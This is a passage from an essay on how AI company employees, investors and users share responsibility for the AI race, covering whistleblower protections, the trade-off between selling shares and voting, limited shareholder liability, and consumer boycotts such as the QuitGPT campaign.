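Another reply is that some safety measures, such as a better alarm or a way of shutting a system down, can limit the damage from a failure without making the system more capable. Others, such as a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, also make the model easier to sell. Early failures also don't always stop companies from building more powerful models. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its work but did not abandon that goal.

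Whether a safety researcher helps with the race depends on what the company does with the work. A new safeguard makes people safer if the company releases the same model with less risk. But if the safeguard leads the company to release a more dangerous model in May instead of waiting until August, the researcher may have helped with the race.

### Leaving, staying and speaking

Coxon stopped working for both companies and, according to Stanciuc, left the industry. Leaving ends a person's complicity in what the company does next and, as Glover noted, makes it easier to criticise the work without looking like a hypocrite.

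*Do you work at an AI lab?*, an appeal on an online forum, asks employees of AI companies to quit at once. One reader disagreed, despite putting the chance that AI would kill everyone above 50%. The reader thought a replacement would probably be almost as good at the research and care much less about the danger, so worried employees should stay until many of them could press for a pause together. When the author suggested a strike or a union, the reader expected strikers to be fired but thought they might achieve something in a year or two. The reader liked the idea of a union, though it might put salaries ahead of survival.

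A strike would avoid the main weakness of quitting, which is that a company can usually replace one person who resigns. It couldn't easily replace several hundred specialists who stopped work together, and they could come back if it changed course. The 1,171 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest that the obstacle isn't a shortage of people who agree. But signing a statement is much less risky than striking, and nobody knows how many of the signatories would strike.

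The case for staying depends heavily on the job. Suppose a frontier researcher saves the company 20 days a year, as in the earlier example, and stays to argue for longer tests. The researcher would have to win 20 extra days of testing every year to cancel out that speedup. If a substitute would have saved 18 of those days anyway, winning two would be enough. A safety researcher whose work doesn't speed anything up has no speedup to offset and can do good with much less influence.

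In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why he joined the developer to help design the character of its models. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, and feels worse when he imagines the industry without it, but he is less sure of this than he would like. He doesn't think the answer settles whether to work there, because a person's work can do good inside an institution that does harm.

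This is plausible for some safety jobs, but it leaves out how an employee's presence adds to the company's reputation. If a company uses its reputation to attract staff and investors, every respected safety researcher it employs helps it do so. Carlsmith sees this problem and wrote the essay partly to show how limited his endorsement was. He also worried that owning shares in the company might make him reluctant to harm its profits, and planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave. That is good practice for anyone who stays in order to influence a company. It also helps to decide beforehand what would count as failure, because disappointments are easy to explain away one at a time.

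People can speak publicly whichever choice they make, as Hubinger did. His reply probably made Coxon's warning more credible, and it gave the public information it could not get elsewhere. But someone who admits to imposing a grave risk has met only the duty to be honest about it, and still has to justify imposing it.

The warning's effect is hard to judge. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders cited them while promising a bill to pause AI development. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but paddo (2026) points out in *I Agree With Jacob* that they agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wanted to slow down without stopping. Forlini (2026) complained in *An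 ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger. That is a little unfair, because he had mentioned a ban, and someone who warns of a danger doesn't need to know how to prevent it.

### What employees are allowed to say

Researchers are unlikely to fulfil a duty to warn the public if their company can sue or ruin them for it. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after an outcry. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce such agreements against people who raise concerns about risk, to provide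 an anonymous way of reporting to boards and regulators, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed.

Some employees can negotiate more freedom to publish. Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would get approval to write about his work there, but could otherwise publish freely if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. A less prominent recruit probably couldn't get the same deal and would have to rely more on the law.

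| | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, since January 2026 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | Federal authorities, the state attorney general, or certain people inside the company |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body, usually after trying to tell the employer |
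| The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, former workers and contractors, among others | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | The company or the authorities, and the public in some cases |

The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. But it protects safety researchers much better than frontier researchers, who work to make models more capable and may know just as much about the models' flaws. Frontier researchers and support workers in California have to rely on a general law that protects employees who report lawbreaking.

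The EU's rules give the most protection to workers who go public. They can protect a worker who goes to a newspaper after the authorities have failed to act in time, or who has good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public. But they cover only suspected breaches of EU law.

These laws would help a researcher who discovered that the company had hidden failed tests from a regulator, but they would have done much less for Coxon. He objected to a strategy that his employer's chief executive had published on a personal website, and he reported no secret or crime. An American employee who posts the same criticism depends mostly on the employer's tolerance to keep the job. US labour law protects many employees who act together to improve their working conditions, but it is far from clear that a product's danger to other people counts as a working condition.

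## Investors: founders' backers, shareholders and savers

A chief executive who wants ten more weeks of testing needs the board to accept the delay, and shareholders usually choose the board. Most shareholders know much less about the danger than employees do, but a few have more power over a developer's pace than almost anyone who works there. An investor's responsibility depends largely on whether their money reached the developer and on what they could make the developer do.

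### New shares and second-hand shares

A saver's index fund mostly buys existing shares, so the money goes to the previous owners. But someone who bought 1,000 dollars of new shares from Anthropic when it went public in November 2026 gave the company that money to spend on chips and researchers.

Early investment can matter more than its size suggests. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long worried about AI, led a funding round that raised $124 million for Anthropic. A company with no product has fewer possible backers than one worth $1.5 trillion, so each dollar probably made more difference then than a dollar invested in 2026. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) makes a similar point about new projects in general. If one investor refuses a project that looks profitable, others will fund it. An investor changes more by funding something worthwhile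 that nobody else would fund, such as safety research that will never earn its money back.

### A board seat, a large fund and a pension

An investor who sits on a developer's board can vote on releases and help dismiss the chief executive, and so can't claim to have only provided money. A large backer may have power even without a board seat. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the company but had no seat on its board. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his staff, and he was back in charge of OpenAI within five days.

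A fund that holds 5% of a developer sees little that the public doesn't, but it can question the managers and vote on who sits on the board. An index fund can't easily sell, because it has promised to hold every company in its index, so it can mainly talk to managers and vote. It is at fault if it always votes with the managers and never looks at how they handle safety. Some founders, however, hold special shares that make them almost impossible to outvote. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls around 60% of the votes at Meta.

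A saver normally has no vote, because the fund owns the shares and votes on behalf of everyone in it. The saver can switch to a different fund, or tell the current one how to vote if it asks. That might take an afternoon every few years, and a saver probably doesn't owe much more than that.

### What selling does to a company

People who sell shares in a company they disapprove of often hope to make it harder for the company to raise money. If enough people sell, the price falls until someone else is willing to buy. The company then gets less for each new share, so its cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors, goes up. Some projects are then no longer worth funding.

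Berk and van Binsbergen calculated how large this effect is. They compared a market in which everyone will hold any share with one in which some investors refuse to hold "dirty" shares, meaning those of companies they consider harmful. Berk and van Binsbergen's 2023 slides give the extra return that dirty companies must offer, compared with clean ones, as approximately

$$M \times V_D \times \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \times (1-\rho^2).$$

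$M$ is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, $V_D$ is the dirty companies' share of the market, and $\gamma$ is the fraction of money whose owners refuse to hold dirty shares. $\rho$ is the correlation between dirty and clean shares. If $\rho$ is close to 1, the two are good substitutes, so other investors need only a tiny discount to hold more dirty shares and fewer clean ones.

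For the American market, Berk and van Binsbergen used 6% for $M$, 27% for $V_D$, 2% for $\gamma$ and 0.93 for $\rho$:

$$6\% \times 0.27 \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \times (1-0.93^2) \approx 0.0045\%.$$

A company that raised 10 billion dollars would have to earn its investors about 450,000 dollars more a year, which is unlikely to stop it from building anything. Even if investors with a third of all money refused to hold dirty shares, the return such a company must earn would rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Berk and van Binsbergen think these investors would need to own over 80% of the market to make a significant difference.

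They also checked how share prices change when companies join or leave a well-known index of socially responsible American companies. Prices rose by about 0.24% when companies joined, too little to distinguish from chance.

The formula assumes that, apart from the refusal itself, investors care only about risk and return, and that the others can freely buy whatever the refusers sell. This seems reasonable for a trillion-dollar company on the stock market, but less so for a start-up that only five people are willing to fund. AI shares may also be harder to replace than the average dirty share. Suppose AI companies make up 30% of the market, their correlation with other shares is 0.8, and investors holding 10% of the money refuse to buy them. The effect is then about 0.07%, or $7 million a year on $10 billion. This is 16 times the earlier estimate, but still small for a company that expects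 to earn hundreds of millions from that $10 billion.

Selling shares also gives the seller's votes to the buyer. Berk and van Binsbergen point out that the buyer probably cares less about the harm than the seller did, so a company may end up with less demanding shareholders.

### When voting works better

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compare selling with voting. In their model, a company does harm $h$ to the public unless it pays a cost $d$ to prevent it. Each investor gives other people's gains and losses a weight of $\lambda$, which is 0 for someone completely selfish and 1 for someone who cares about a stranger's dollar as much as their own. A shareholder who owns a fraction $s$ of the company votes to prevent the harm if

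$$\lambda\,[h - (1-s)d] > s\,d.$$

The right-hand side is the shareholder's own loss, which is almost zero for someone with a tiny holding. A small shareholder who cares even slightly about other people will therefore vote for prevention whenever it costs less than the harm.

Broccardo and colleagues apply this to the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have burned a toxic chemical instead of releasing it into the Ohio River. Burning it would have cost $19 million and prevented about $350 million in harm. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so they would have lost $3.8 million. They would have voted to burn the chemical only if they valued a stranger's dollar at more than about one cent. A shareholder with $500,000 spread over the whole stock market would have lost only 19 cents. The example is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the Bronfmans had any part in the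 decision.

The same reasoning applies to the developer that could save 10 million dollars by cutting its tests, at an expected cost of 50 million to everyone else. Keeping the tests costs the saver, who owns one five-billionth of the company, a fifth of a cent. An investor with 10% loses a million dollars, and votes for the tests only if they value a stranger's dollar at more than about 2.4 cents of their own money. Small investors may therefore have the least to lose by making a company careful, though they also have the least power over it.

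Selling shares requires much more concern for others than voting does. A vote binds every shareholder, like a tax, while people who sell give up profits that less scrupulous buyers can collect. If every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody in the model would sell unless some investors valued a stranger's dollar at more than about four cents. Voting would clean up every company as long as most investors cared about others at all. But if most investors are completely selfish, voting achieves nothing and selling can do more.

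These results depend on the generous assumptions that everyone knows how large the harm is and what it would cost to prevent, that the vote is binding, and that shareholders weigh the costs as well as the harm. In the United States, most shareholder proposals are only advisory. AI investors also disagree about the size of the harm and even about whether faster development does harm on balance. A well-meaning majority that expects AI to cure cancer will vote for speed, and the model gives no reason to think the majority is right about the facts.

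In a race, a careful company may also lose customers to a rival while it is still testing, which the model leaves out. This could ruin a founder, but a saver whose fund owns both companies loses on one and gains on the other. Large index funds therefore have less reason than most investors to want one developer to beat another, if they own both. They still have to be careful about what they ask for, because arranging a slowdown among competing companies could break competition law.

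Shareholders who vote for caution may still sell their shares to someone who will abandon it. Suppose that longer tests reduce a company's value from 100 to 95. A bidder offers 97 and warns that anyone who holds out will get 96 if the bid succeeds. Each small shareholder reasons that one sale won't decide the outcome and takes the 97. The bidder then cuts the tests and owns a company worth 100. American companies now have strong legal defences against such bids, and few bidders could afford a leading AI developer.

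Savers can affect voting by moving their money to a fund that votes for longer tests, which gives that fund more votes and the old one fewer. Broccardo and colleagues note that BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, has also begun to let some clients decide how to vote. For most savers who worry about AI, either option is likely to do more good than selling their shares, which gives careless shareholders more votes.

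### Refusing to profit

In 1758 the Quakers of Philadelphia told their members to stop keeping slaves. They thought slavery was wrong and did not need to calculate whether one owner's refusal would reduce the number of slaves. Broccardo and colleagues consider this an early case of responsible investing but admit that their model doesn't cover it. An investor might similarly refuse to make money from a company that risks other people's lives, whether or not the refusal slows the company down.

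Not wanting to profit from the race is a good reason not to buy a developer's shares, but a weaker reason to sell them. Someone who bought shares for 1,000 dollars and sells them for 5,000 has made 4,000 dollars from the race. To refuse that profit, they would have to give it away, and they could instead keep the shares, with their vote, and give away the dividends. Benefiting from the race doesn't make a saver complicit in it, but a person may reasonably not want to retire on such money.

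Investors can also sell shares to send a message. Broccardo and colleagues expect a selling campaign to attract more attention than a vote, because it makes the news each time a famous person or institution joins, while newspapers report a vote at most twice. The campaign may change the minds of customers, recruits and legislators even if the share price doesn't move. Nobody will notice a saver's sale, so this works much better for a university or a national pension fund.

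Whether an investor on the board should stay depends on whether they can still win votes. Selling quietly to someone who wants faster releases would probably make things worse. But an investor who has lost every vote on safety for three years is mostly helping the company's reputation by staying, and would do better to resign and explain why.

### Losses that shareholders do not bear

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. Suppose that a developer worth 40 billion dollars could earn an extra 450 million by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance of causing 50 billion dollars in damage. The expected damage is 500 million, so the release does more harm than good on average. But the shareholders can lose only 40 billion, so their expected loss is 400 million. On average, they gain 50 million from the release, and the public bears 100 million in uncompensated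 damage. Even if the accident would cause a trillion dollars in damage, the shareholders' expected loss would still be 400 million.

Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), argue that this rule encourages companies to spend too little on safety and draws too much money into dangerous industries. They propose that shareholders should pay whatever the company can't, in proportion to their holdings. If the accident happened, the developer would pay 40 billion and leave 10 billion unpaid. A shareholder with 2% would owe

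$$0.02 \times 10 \text{ billion} = 200 \text{ million dollars},$$

on top of losing shares that had been worth 800 million. A saver with 200 dollars in the company would owe 50 dollars. Neither bill would imply that its recipient was to blame.

Each shareholder would owe only a fixed share, so nobody would need to worry about whether the others could pay. Hansmann and Kraakman reject the harsher rule, common in partnerships, that lets victims collect everything from whichever owner has money. To stop shareholders from escaping liability by selling at the last minute, they would assign it to whoever held the shares when victims filed their claims, when managers learned that claims were very likely, or when the company dissolved without a successor, whichever came first.

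Collecting from millions of shareholders could still be slow and expensive. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that bankruptcy courts already collect debts from thousands of people, and that large institutions hold much of the stock. LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, objects that their scheme would require thousands of lawsuits and proposes holding the people who controlled the company liable instead. His proposal would fit moral responsibility better, since it would hold the investor who pushed for the release liable and spare the saver. But a company whose shares are widely held may have no single person in control.

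Unlimited liability might also discourage people from investing, or make them spread their money so thinly that nobody has much reason to watch the managers. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that large stakes in risky companies would become less attractive, but think the gain in safety would outweigh this. They expect even a catastrophic judgment to exceed a company's value by no more than about five times that value. A person with 5,000 dollars in the company would then owe 25,000, which is painful but bearable for someone with a portfolio of 100,000.

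That estimate may be too low for AI. If the unpaid damage were a hundred times the company's value, the same person would owe 500,000 dollars and go bankrupt without paying most of it. Spreading investments over many companies wouldn't help much either if the disaster brought down the whole stock market. Proportional liability could therefore make investors take large accidents more seriously, but it couldn't make them pay for a catastrophe.

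Investors can be sued for their own conduct, because limited liability protects them only as shareholders. This is why a family could sue Google as well as Character.AI, the chatbot company Google had backed.

### The United Nations' three-part test

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights give investors duties that apply before anyone is hurt. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in 2011, and many governments and companies use them, though they are not legally binding. They distinguish between causing harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship. The examples below assume that a developer skipped its tests and that its model then shut down a hospital's computers.

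| Connection to the harm | Example | What the principles expect |
|---|---|---|
| Causing it | The developer | Stop, and help to repair the harm |
| Contributing to it | An investor who pressed the developer to skip the tests | Stop contributing, press the developer to change, and help to repair the harm |
| Direct link | A fund that merely owned shares | Press the developer to change, and consider leaving if that fails |

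Under this test, each kind of connection carries a different duty, whereas the earlier table graded complicity. The test also partly settles the choice between voting and selling, because a fund should normally try to change a company before selling its shares.

Some investors have said that a small shareholding is too weak a connection to give them any responsibility. Norway's sovereign wealth fund argued this about similar guidelines from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, after a complaint about its stake of less than 1% in the steel company POSCO. In 2013 the Norwegian body that handles such complaints rejected the argument. John Ruggie, who wrote the Guiding Principles, also said that they apply to institutional investors (Brooksbank, 2015, *Human rights principles clearly apply to minority investors*). A small holding may reduce what a fund can achieve, but the fund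 still has to try. Savers have no such duty, because the principles cover businesses and states, not private individuals.

The *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published in February 2026, applies the same three-part test to AI. The guidance is voluntary and covers everyone who supplies what AI developers need, including banks, venture capital firms and other providers of capital. A pension fund that followed its six steps would write a policy on AI risks, look for dangers in the companies it owns, press those companies to reduce them, check whether they did, publish the results, and help to remedy any harm where appropriate.

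OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* welcomes the approach but criticises the text for failing to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment. This could matter a good deal to investors, who are unlikely to look for risks that nobody has listed. The guidance also works best for harms that an investor can trace to one company. If every developer tests a little less because the others do, a fund can follow all six steps with each company and still own shares in companies that are racing dangerously.

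### What AI investors did in 2025 and 2026

The largest investors have had the most influence when a developer needed new money. In March 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead a funding round of up to 40 billion dollars for OpenAI. The total would fall to 20 billion if OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled, did not become a more conventional business by the end of the year. An investor that sets such a condition influences the developer as well as owning part of it, and so shares responsibility for the result.

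OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, as Anthropic already was. In Delaware, where both companies are registered, directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of other people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. This gives directors who want to delay a model some legal protection from shareholders who want it sooner. But only shareholders with large enough holdings, not members of the public, can sue directors who neglect this duty.

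Some safeguards go further by limiting shareholders' influence over the board. In 2023 Anthropic gave a trust the power to choose a growing number of its directors. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, although a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement. OpenAI's nonprofit kept the power to appoint the new company's directors. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that those directors would consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. If they keep to this, the directors should disregard investors' demands for faster releases when they discuss whether a model is safe.

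Shareholders of the big listed technology companies have mostly used their votes to ask for information. At Apple's annual meeting in February 2024, a request for a report on its use of AI won 37.5% of the vote, which is high for a proposal the board opposed. Companies have since found it easier to leave such proposals off the ballot, because in November 2025 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, said they would stop reviewing most companies' reasons for doing so for the coming season.

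Investors reacted nervously when the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026. Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) found that shares in chip makers fell most on the following Monday, though they were still up nearly 60% for the year. One fund manager, Chuck Carlson, predicted that once OpenAI and Anthropic were public companies, "shareholders are going to be demanding of them to continue to grow". Another, Erik Kratz, thought a credible safety framework would make long-term AI spending easier to finance. He worried more about excessive regulation than about a slowdown.

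Kratz's view fits what happened in November, when Anthropic's shares rose after it delayed its next round of training. Investors who sold chip shares in September may not have been demanding speed either, but only expecting lower profits. Still, managers who own shares lose money when the price falls, whatever the sellers' reasons. Large investors could ease this pressure by telling a board in advance that they would support a delay for safety, which would require little of them.

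People who buy shares in a public offering can less easily claim ignorance than savers can, because American law requires a company to describe the main risks of the investment before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI was unusually frank with its early private investors, telling them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". But such warnings are about the risk to the buyer's money. Shareholders lose no more in a disaster that costs the public ten times what the company is worth than in one that only bankrupts it, so a prospectus can describe their risk accurately while covering little of the risk to everyone else.

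## Users and citizens

Many of the people who bear that wider risk also help fund it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in four American adults use an AI chatbot every day and that majorities think AI is advancing too quickly. Users are plainly responsible for what they do with an AI system, but it is much less clear whether supporting developers with their money and attention also makes them responsible for the race.

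### Using a system and supporting its maker

In 2023 two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up, and a judge fined them and their firm 5,000 dollars. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, so they had little excuse. But their fault had nothing to do with competition, since they would have been just as much to blame if OpenAI had no competitors. A colleague who checks every citation avoids that fault but still pays OpenAI the same 20 dollars a month.

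Companies sometimes talk as if responsible use were enough. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* accuses the industry of shirking its own responsibility, and quotes Sam Altman telling the US Senate that OpenAI wants to "give adult users a lot of freedom" and trust them to be responsible. That is sensible when a customer wants help with a rude poem. But customers can't check whether a developer tested its model for twelve weeks or two, and they can't make up for skipped testing by using the model carefully.

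### Fees, data and demand

OpenAI was earning more than 20 billion dollars a year by late 2025 and aimed for about 30 billion in 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* The article's estimates imply that about a billion people use ChatGPT each week and that perhaps one in twenty pays. A subscription of 240 dollars a year is one part in 125 million of the company's 2026 target. How much losing one subscription would affect the pace of development depends on the thresholds and slack discussed earlier.

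Free users cost a company money to serve, but they can also benefit it. Developers can often train on their conversations unless they opt out, some developers now sell advertisements, and a large audience impresses investors. The Guardian's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026) urged free users to delete the app because "your conversations still feed the machine". A reader of the forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* wondered whether leaving the free version would help OpenAI on balance, since the company would need less computing power. If a free user costs 12 dollars a year to serve and brings in 8 dollars from advertisements, the company saves 4 dollars when that user leaves. Leaving would then help the company unless the user's data and place in its user statistics are worth more than 4 dollars.

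A business that buys AI for its staff contributes far more. If it has 5,000 employees and pays 30 dollars a month for each, it spends 1.8 million dollars a year, as much as 7,500 subscribers. The few managers who make that decision can bargain. They could refuse to sign unless the developer lets outsiders test its models, whereas a subscriber can only accept the terms or go without. The law also gives some duties to organisations that deploy AI. Managers may also decide whether their employees use AI. In the United States, daily use of AI at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). An employee who has to use an assistant to keep a job adds to the demand for AI, but the employer bears most of the responsibility for that.

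### How much an ordinary user can be blamed for

Few users can claim they weren't warned about AI after Coxon's posts and the AI companies' own calls for a slower pace. But they can't tell from a general warning whether their own 20-dollar subscriptions make the danger worse, and experts can't settle that question either.

Users also seem to know less than they think. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a summer 2026 survey of a non-random sample of 5,154 adults, 59% of whom said they understood the basics of how AI works. Asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they were right 48% of the time on average, about as often as if they had guessed. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was only 49%. This lack of knowledge is a partial excuse at best, since people can know that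 AI may be dangerous without understanding how it works.

Subscribers benefit from AI too, which doesn't make them complicit but may affect what they owe. Someone who never uses AI faces the same risk of a disaster without getting benefits such as help with writing letters. So if longer tests added a dollar a month to the price, subscribers would have little right to complain. Ten million subscribers would then pay an extra 120 million dollars a year, twelve times the cost of the ten weeks of tests in the earlier example.

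Those ten million people also have power as a group, because no developer could ignore a threat by all of them to leave. It would be unreasonable to blame one subscriber for failing to organise the rest, but it is more reasonable to expect subscribers to help once a campaign exists and joining it takes a few minutes.

Some people can't easily stop using AI. Stacker's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out that AI already runs inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones, so a person can cancel a subscription but can't avoid AI altogether. The person who posted Bregman's case for a boycott disclosed that their organisation, OneDay Health, still used OpenAI's model in a tool that supports clinical decisions. A health worker who uses that tool seems less to blame than someone who pays out of habit for an assistant they hardly open.

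An ordinary subscriber therefore bears very little blame for the race, and perhaps none. The case is stronger against a manager who understands the risks, buys for thousands of people and never asks the developer a question.

### The carbon footprint comparison

Companies have an interest in making their customers' share of responsibility look larger. In the mid-2000s the oil company BP popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint, with advertisements that asked people about theirs and a calculator to work it out. In 2021 the researchers Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes analysed decades of ExxonMobil documents and found that its public statements emphasised consumers' demand for energy in a way that shifted responsibility away from the company.

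A claim can be true even if it benefits an oil company. Someone who flies every month does a lot of damage, regardless of who invented the carbon footprint calculator. BP's motive is a reason to check the claim and to notice what BP left out of its advertisements. Governments and companies decide whether a town has buses, and a commuter in a town without them can't cut their emissions much.

AI companies have a weaker case than oil companies for holding their customers responsible. A driver pollutes directly by burning fuel, but a subscriber who uses AI to draft a letter endangers nobody by doing so. The danger comes from the next model, which the developer builds at a speed it chooses. No calculator could convert a subscription into the number of days by which it speeds up the race, so a user's "race footprint" would be little more than a guess.

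### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

The QuitGPT campaign began in early 2026 after the public learned of political donations by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports that he gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Donald Trump, and another $25 million to Leading the Future. The campaign grew when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. In Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026), the organisers say OpenAI stepped in within hours of Anthropic refusing to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight.

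In an interview in *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers demanded that OpenAI's executives stop all donations to Trump and to the technology industry's political groups, and that the company refuse to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. They said they would end the boycott only once OpenAI had met these demands and someone had verified it. None of the demands concerns the pace of AI development. Even if OpenAI met them all, the boycott would show only that customers can change a company's politics, which is easier than making it slow down while its rivals continue.

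The campaign's size is hard to establish. Organisers first claimed 17,000 pledges, which TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* called difficult to verify. The forum post about Bregman gave 700,000, and a comment below it soon raised this to 1.2 million. By 9 March, *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott* (Bhargava, 2026) reported that more than 2.5 million people had left, but in June Everything-PR was still reporting 700,000 pledges. These numbers probably measure different things. One forum reader noticed that the campaign's website let visitors tick several boxes, only one of which said that they had cancelled a subscription, and that the counter seemed to include anyone who ticked any of them.

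One sign that doesn't come from the organisers is the rise of Anthropic's Claude app to first place in Apple's App Store, which Bhargava also reported. So a lot of people downloaded Claude, but the ranking doesn't show how many of them stopped paying OpenAI, or whether they came because of the boycott or because of news coverage of Anthropic's quarrel with the government.

Even the highest count would have cost OpenAI little. If all 2.5 million people had been paying 20 dollars a month, the company would have lost

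$$2.5 \text{ million} \times 240 = 600 \text{ million dollars a year},$$

or 2% of its target for 2026. For a company that hoped to add about 10 billion dollars in a year, this is roughly three weeks' growth. The Algorithmic Bridge imagines 10 million departures, of whom 5% had been paying. That would cost 120 million dollars a year, or 0.4% of the target (the article makes it 0.33%). The campaign could still have hurt OpenAI in other ways, such as by putting off recruits or investors. It was still active when Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, described it in June, as OpenAI considered a stock market listing.

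Boycotts work better when most customers join. Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, made up about three quarters of the city's bus passengers when they stopped riding in December 1955, and they stayed off the buses for 381 days. Even then, it took a court ruling to end segregation on the buses.

### Switching to a rival

Bregman argued that switching from ChatGPT to an equally good assistant takes ten seconds. That makes the boycott easy to join but a poor way to slow a race. If Firm A earns 30 billion dollars, Firm B earns 20 billion, and customers move 2 billion from A to B, the firms still have 50 billion between them to spend on chips and researchers. The gap between them shrinks from 10 billion to 6 billion, which may encourage A to hurry. If customers moved the money from B to A instead, A would have a larger lead, which it might use either to test more or to get further ahead.

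Switching can still do some good if B is more careful, or if A copies B's good practices to win its customers back. This is Amodei's race to the top, except that the companies compete for customers instead of recruits. But customers have to know which company is more careful, which is difficult even on a single issue. The commenter who gave the figure of 1.2 million added that Anthropic had itself agreed to let the US government use its systems for missile and cyber defence.

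Customers who want to slow the whole race would have to spend less on all the leading developers. Boycotting one company can do little about speed, because its leading rivals are also moving fast. A boycott of one company is better suited to changing a policy its rivals don't share, such as whether it sells to the army.

### Hussain's objection to consumer power

A boycott that worked might still be undemocratic. In 2012 the philosopher Waheed Hussain argued that people who use their buying power to change society can become vigilantes, who impose their own idea of justice without going through a democratic process. Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* uses pharmacies as an example. If customers may press a company to cut its emissions, a town's religious majority could presumably threaten to boycott any pharmacy that sells contraceptives, and so take away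 something that the law allows everyone to buy. Money is also distributed less equally than votes, which gives richer customers more influence.

Hussain did not object to people shopping for price and quality. He also thought consumer pressure could be acceptable as an early stage of lawmaking, provided campaigners respected basic liberties, appealed to a reasonable idea of the common good, debated the matter openly and left the final decision to democratic institutions. QuitGPT meets some of these conditions better than others. It states its aims openly and appeals to the public interest, but it wants executives to give up a lawful political activity and wants to limit what an elected government can buy.

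Fink and Schubert argue in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism* that Hussain's position is incoherent because it holds people to different standards depending on their motives. If two customers leave ChatGPT on the same day, one because a rival is cheaper and the other because of the Pentagon deal, OpenAI loses 20 dollars a month from each. Yet on his view only the second has to consider whether the decision respects democracy. Hussain could reply that customers who organise a threat have power that a lone bargain hunter lacks. That seems right, but it makes the standard depend on how many people act together and what they can force others to do, so a single subscriber who cancels on principle does nothing wrong.

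MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, defend what they call market vigilantism as one way of changing the world, alongside political activism, volunteering and donations. Matsuo (2023) defends a more restrained version. He notes that many people hope consumers can fill the gaps where national governments struggle to regulate companies that operate across borders. This matters for AI because a subscriber in Kenya or Brazil has no vote in the countries where the leading developers are based.

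Hussain's worry is serious when customers can deprive a minority of something it needs, but it has much less force when people stop paying for a product they object to. Developers also have little standing to complain that a boycott bypasses democracy, because they expose everyone to a risk that no electorate has approved.

### Why the main duty may be political

Sinnott-Armstrong and Young both thought that ordinary people should press for political change. The best argument for this view in the AI race is that a law can bind every developer, while a customer can only move money from one to another.

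People who don't use AI can also take part in politics. They share the danger but have no subscription to cancel. Prospect warns that ethical shopping encourages people to think of themselves as consumers rather than citizens. It adds that asking a shop or restaurant questions can achieve more than silently refusing to buy. A legislator who receives a letter about testing knows what the writer wants, whereas a developer can't tell whether a subscriber cancelled in protest or out of boredom.

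QuitGPT's organisers have moved in this direction. In *Bleeding the Future*, they and more than 50 other groups ask politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future. Hussain would presumably object less to this than to the boycott, because it leaves the decision to voters and the people they elect.

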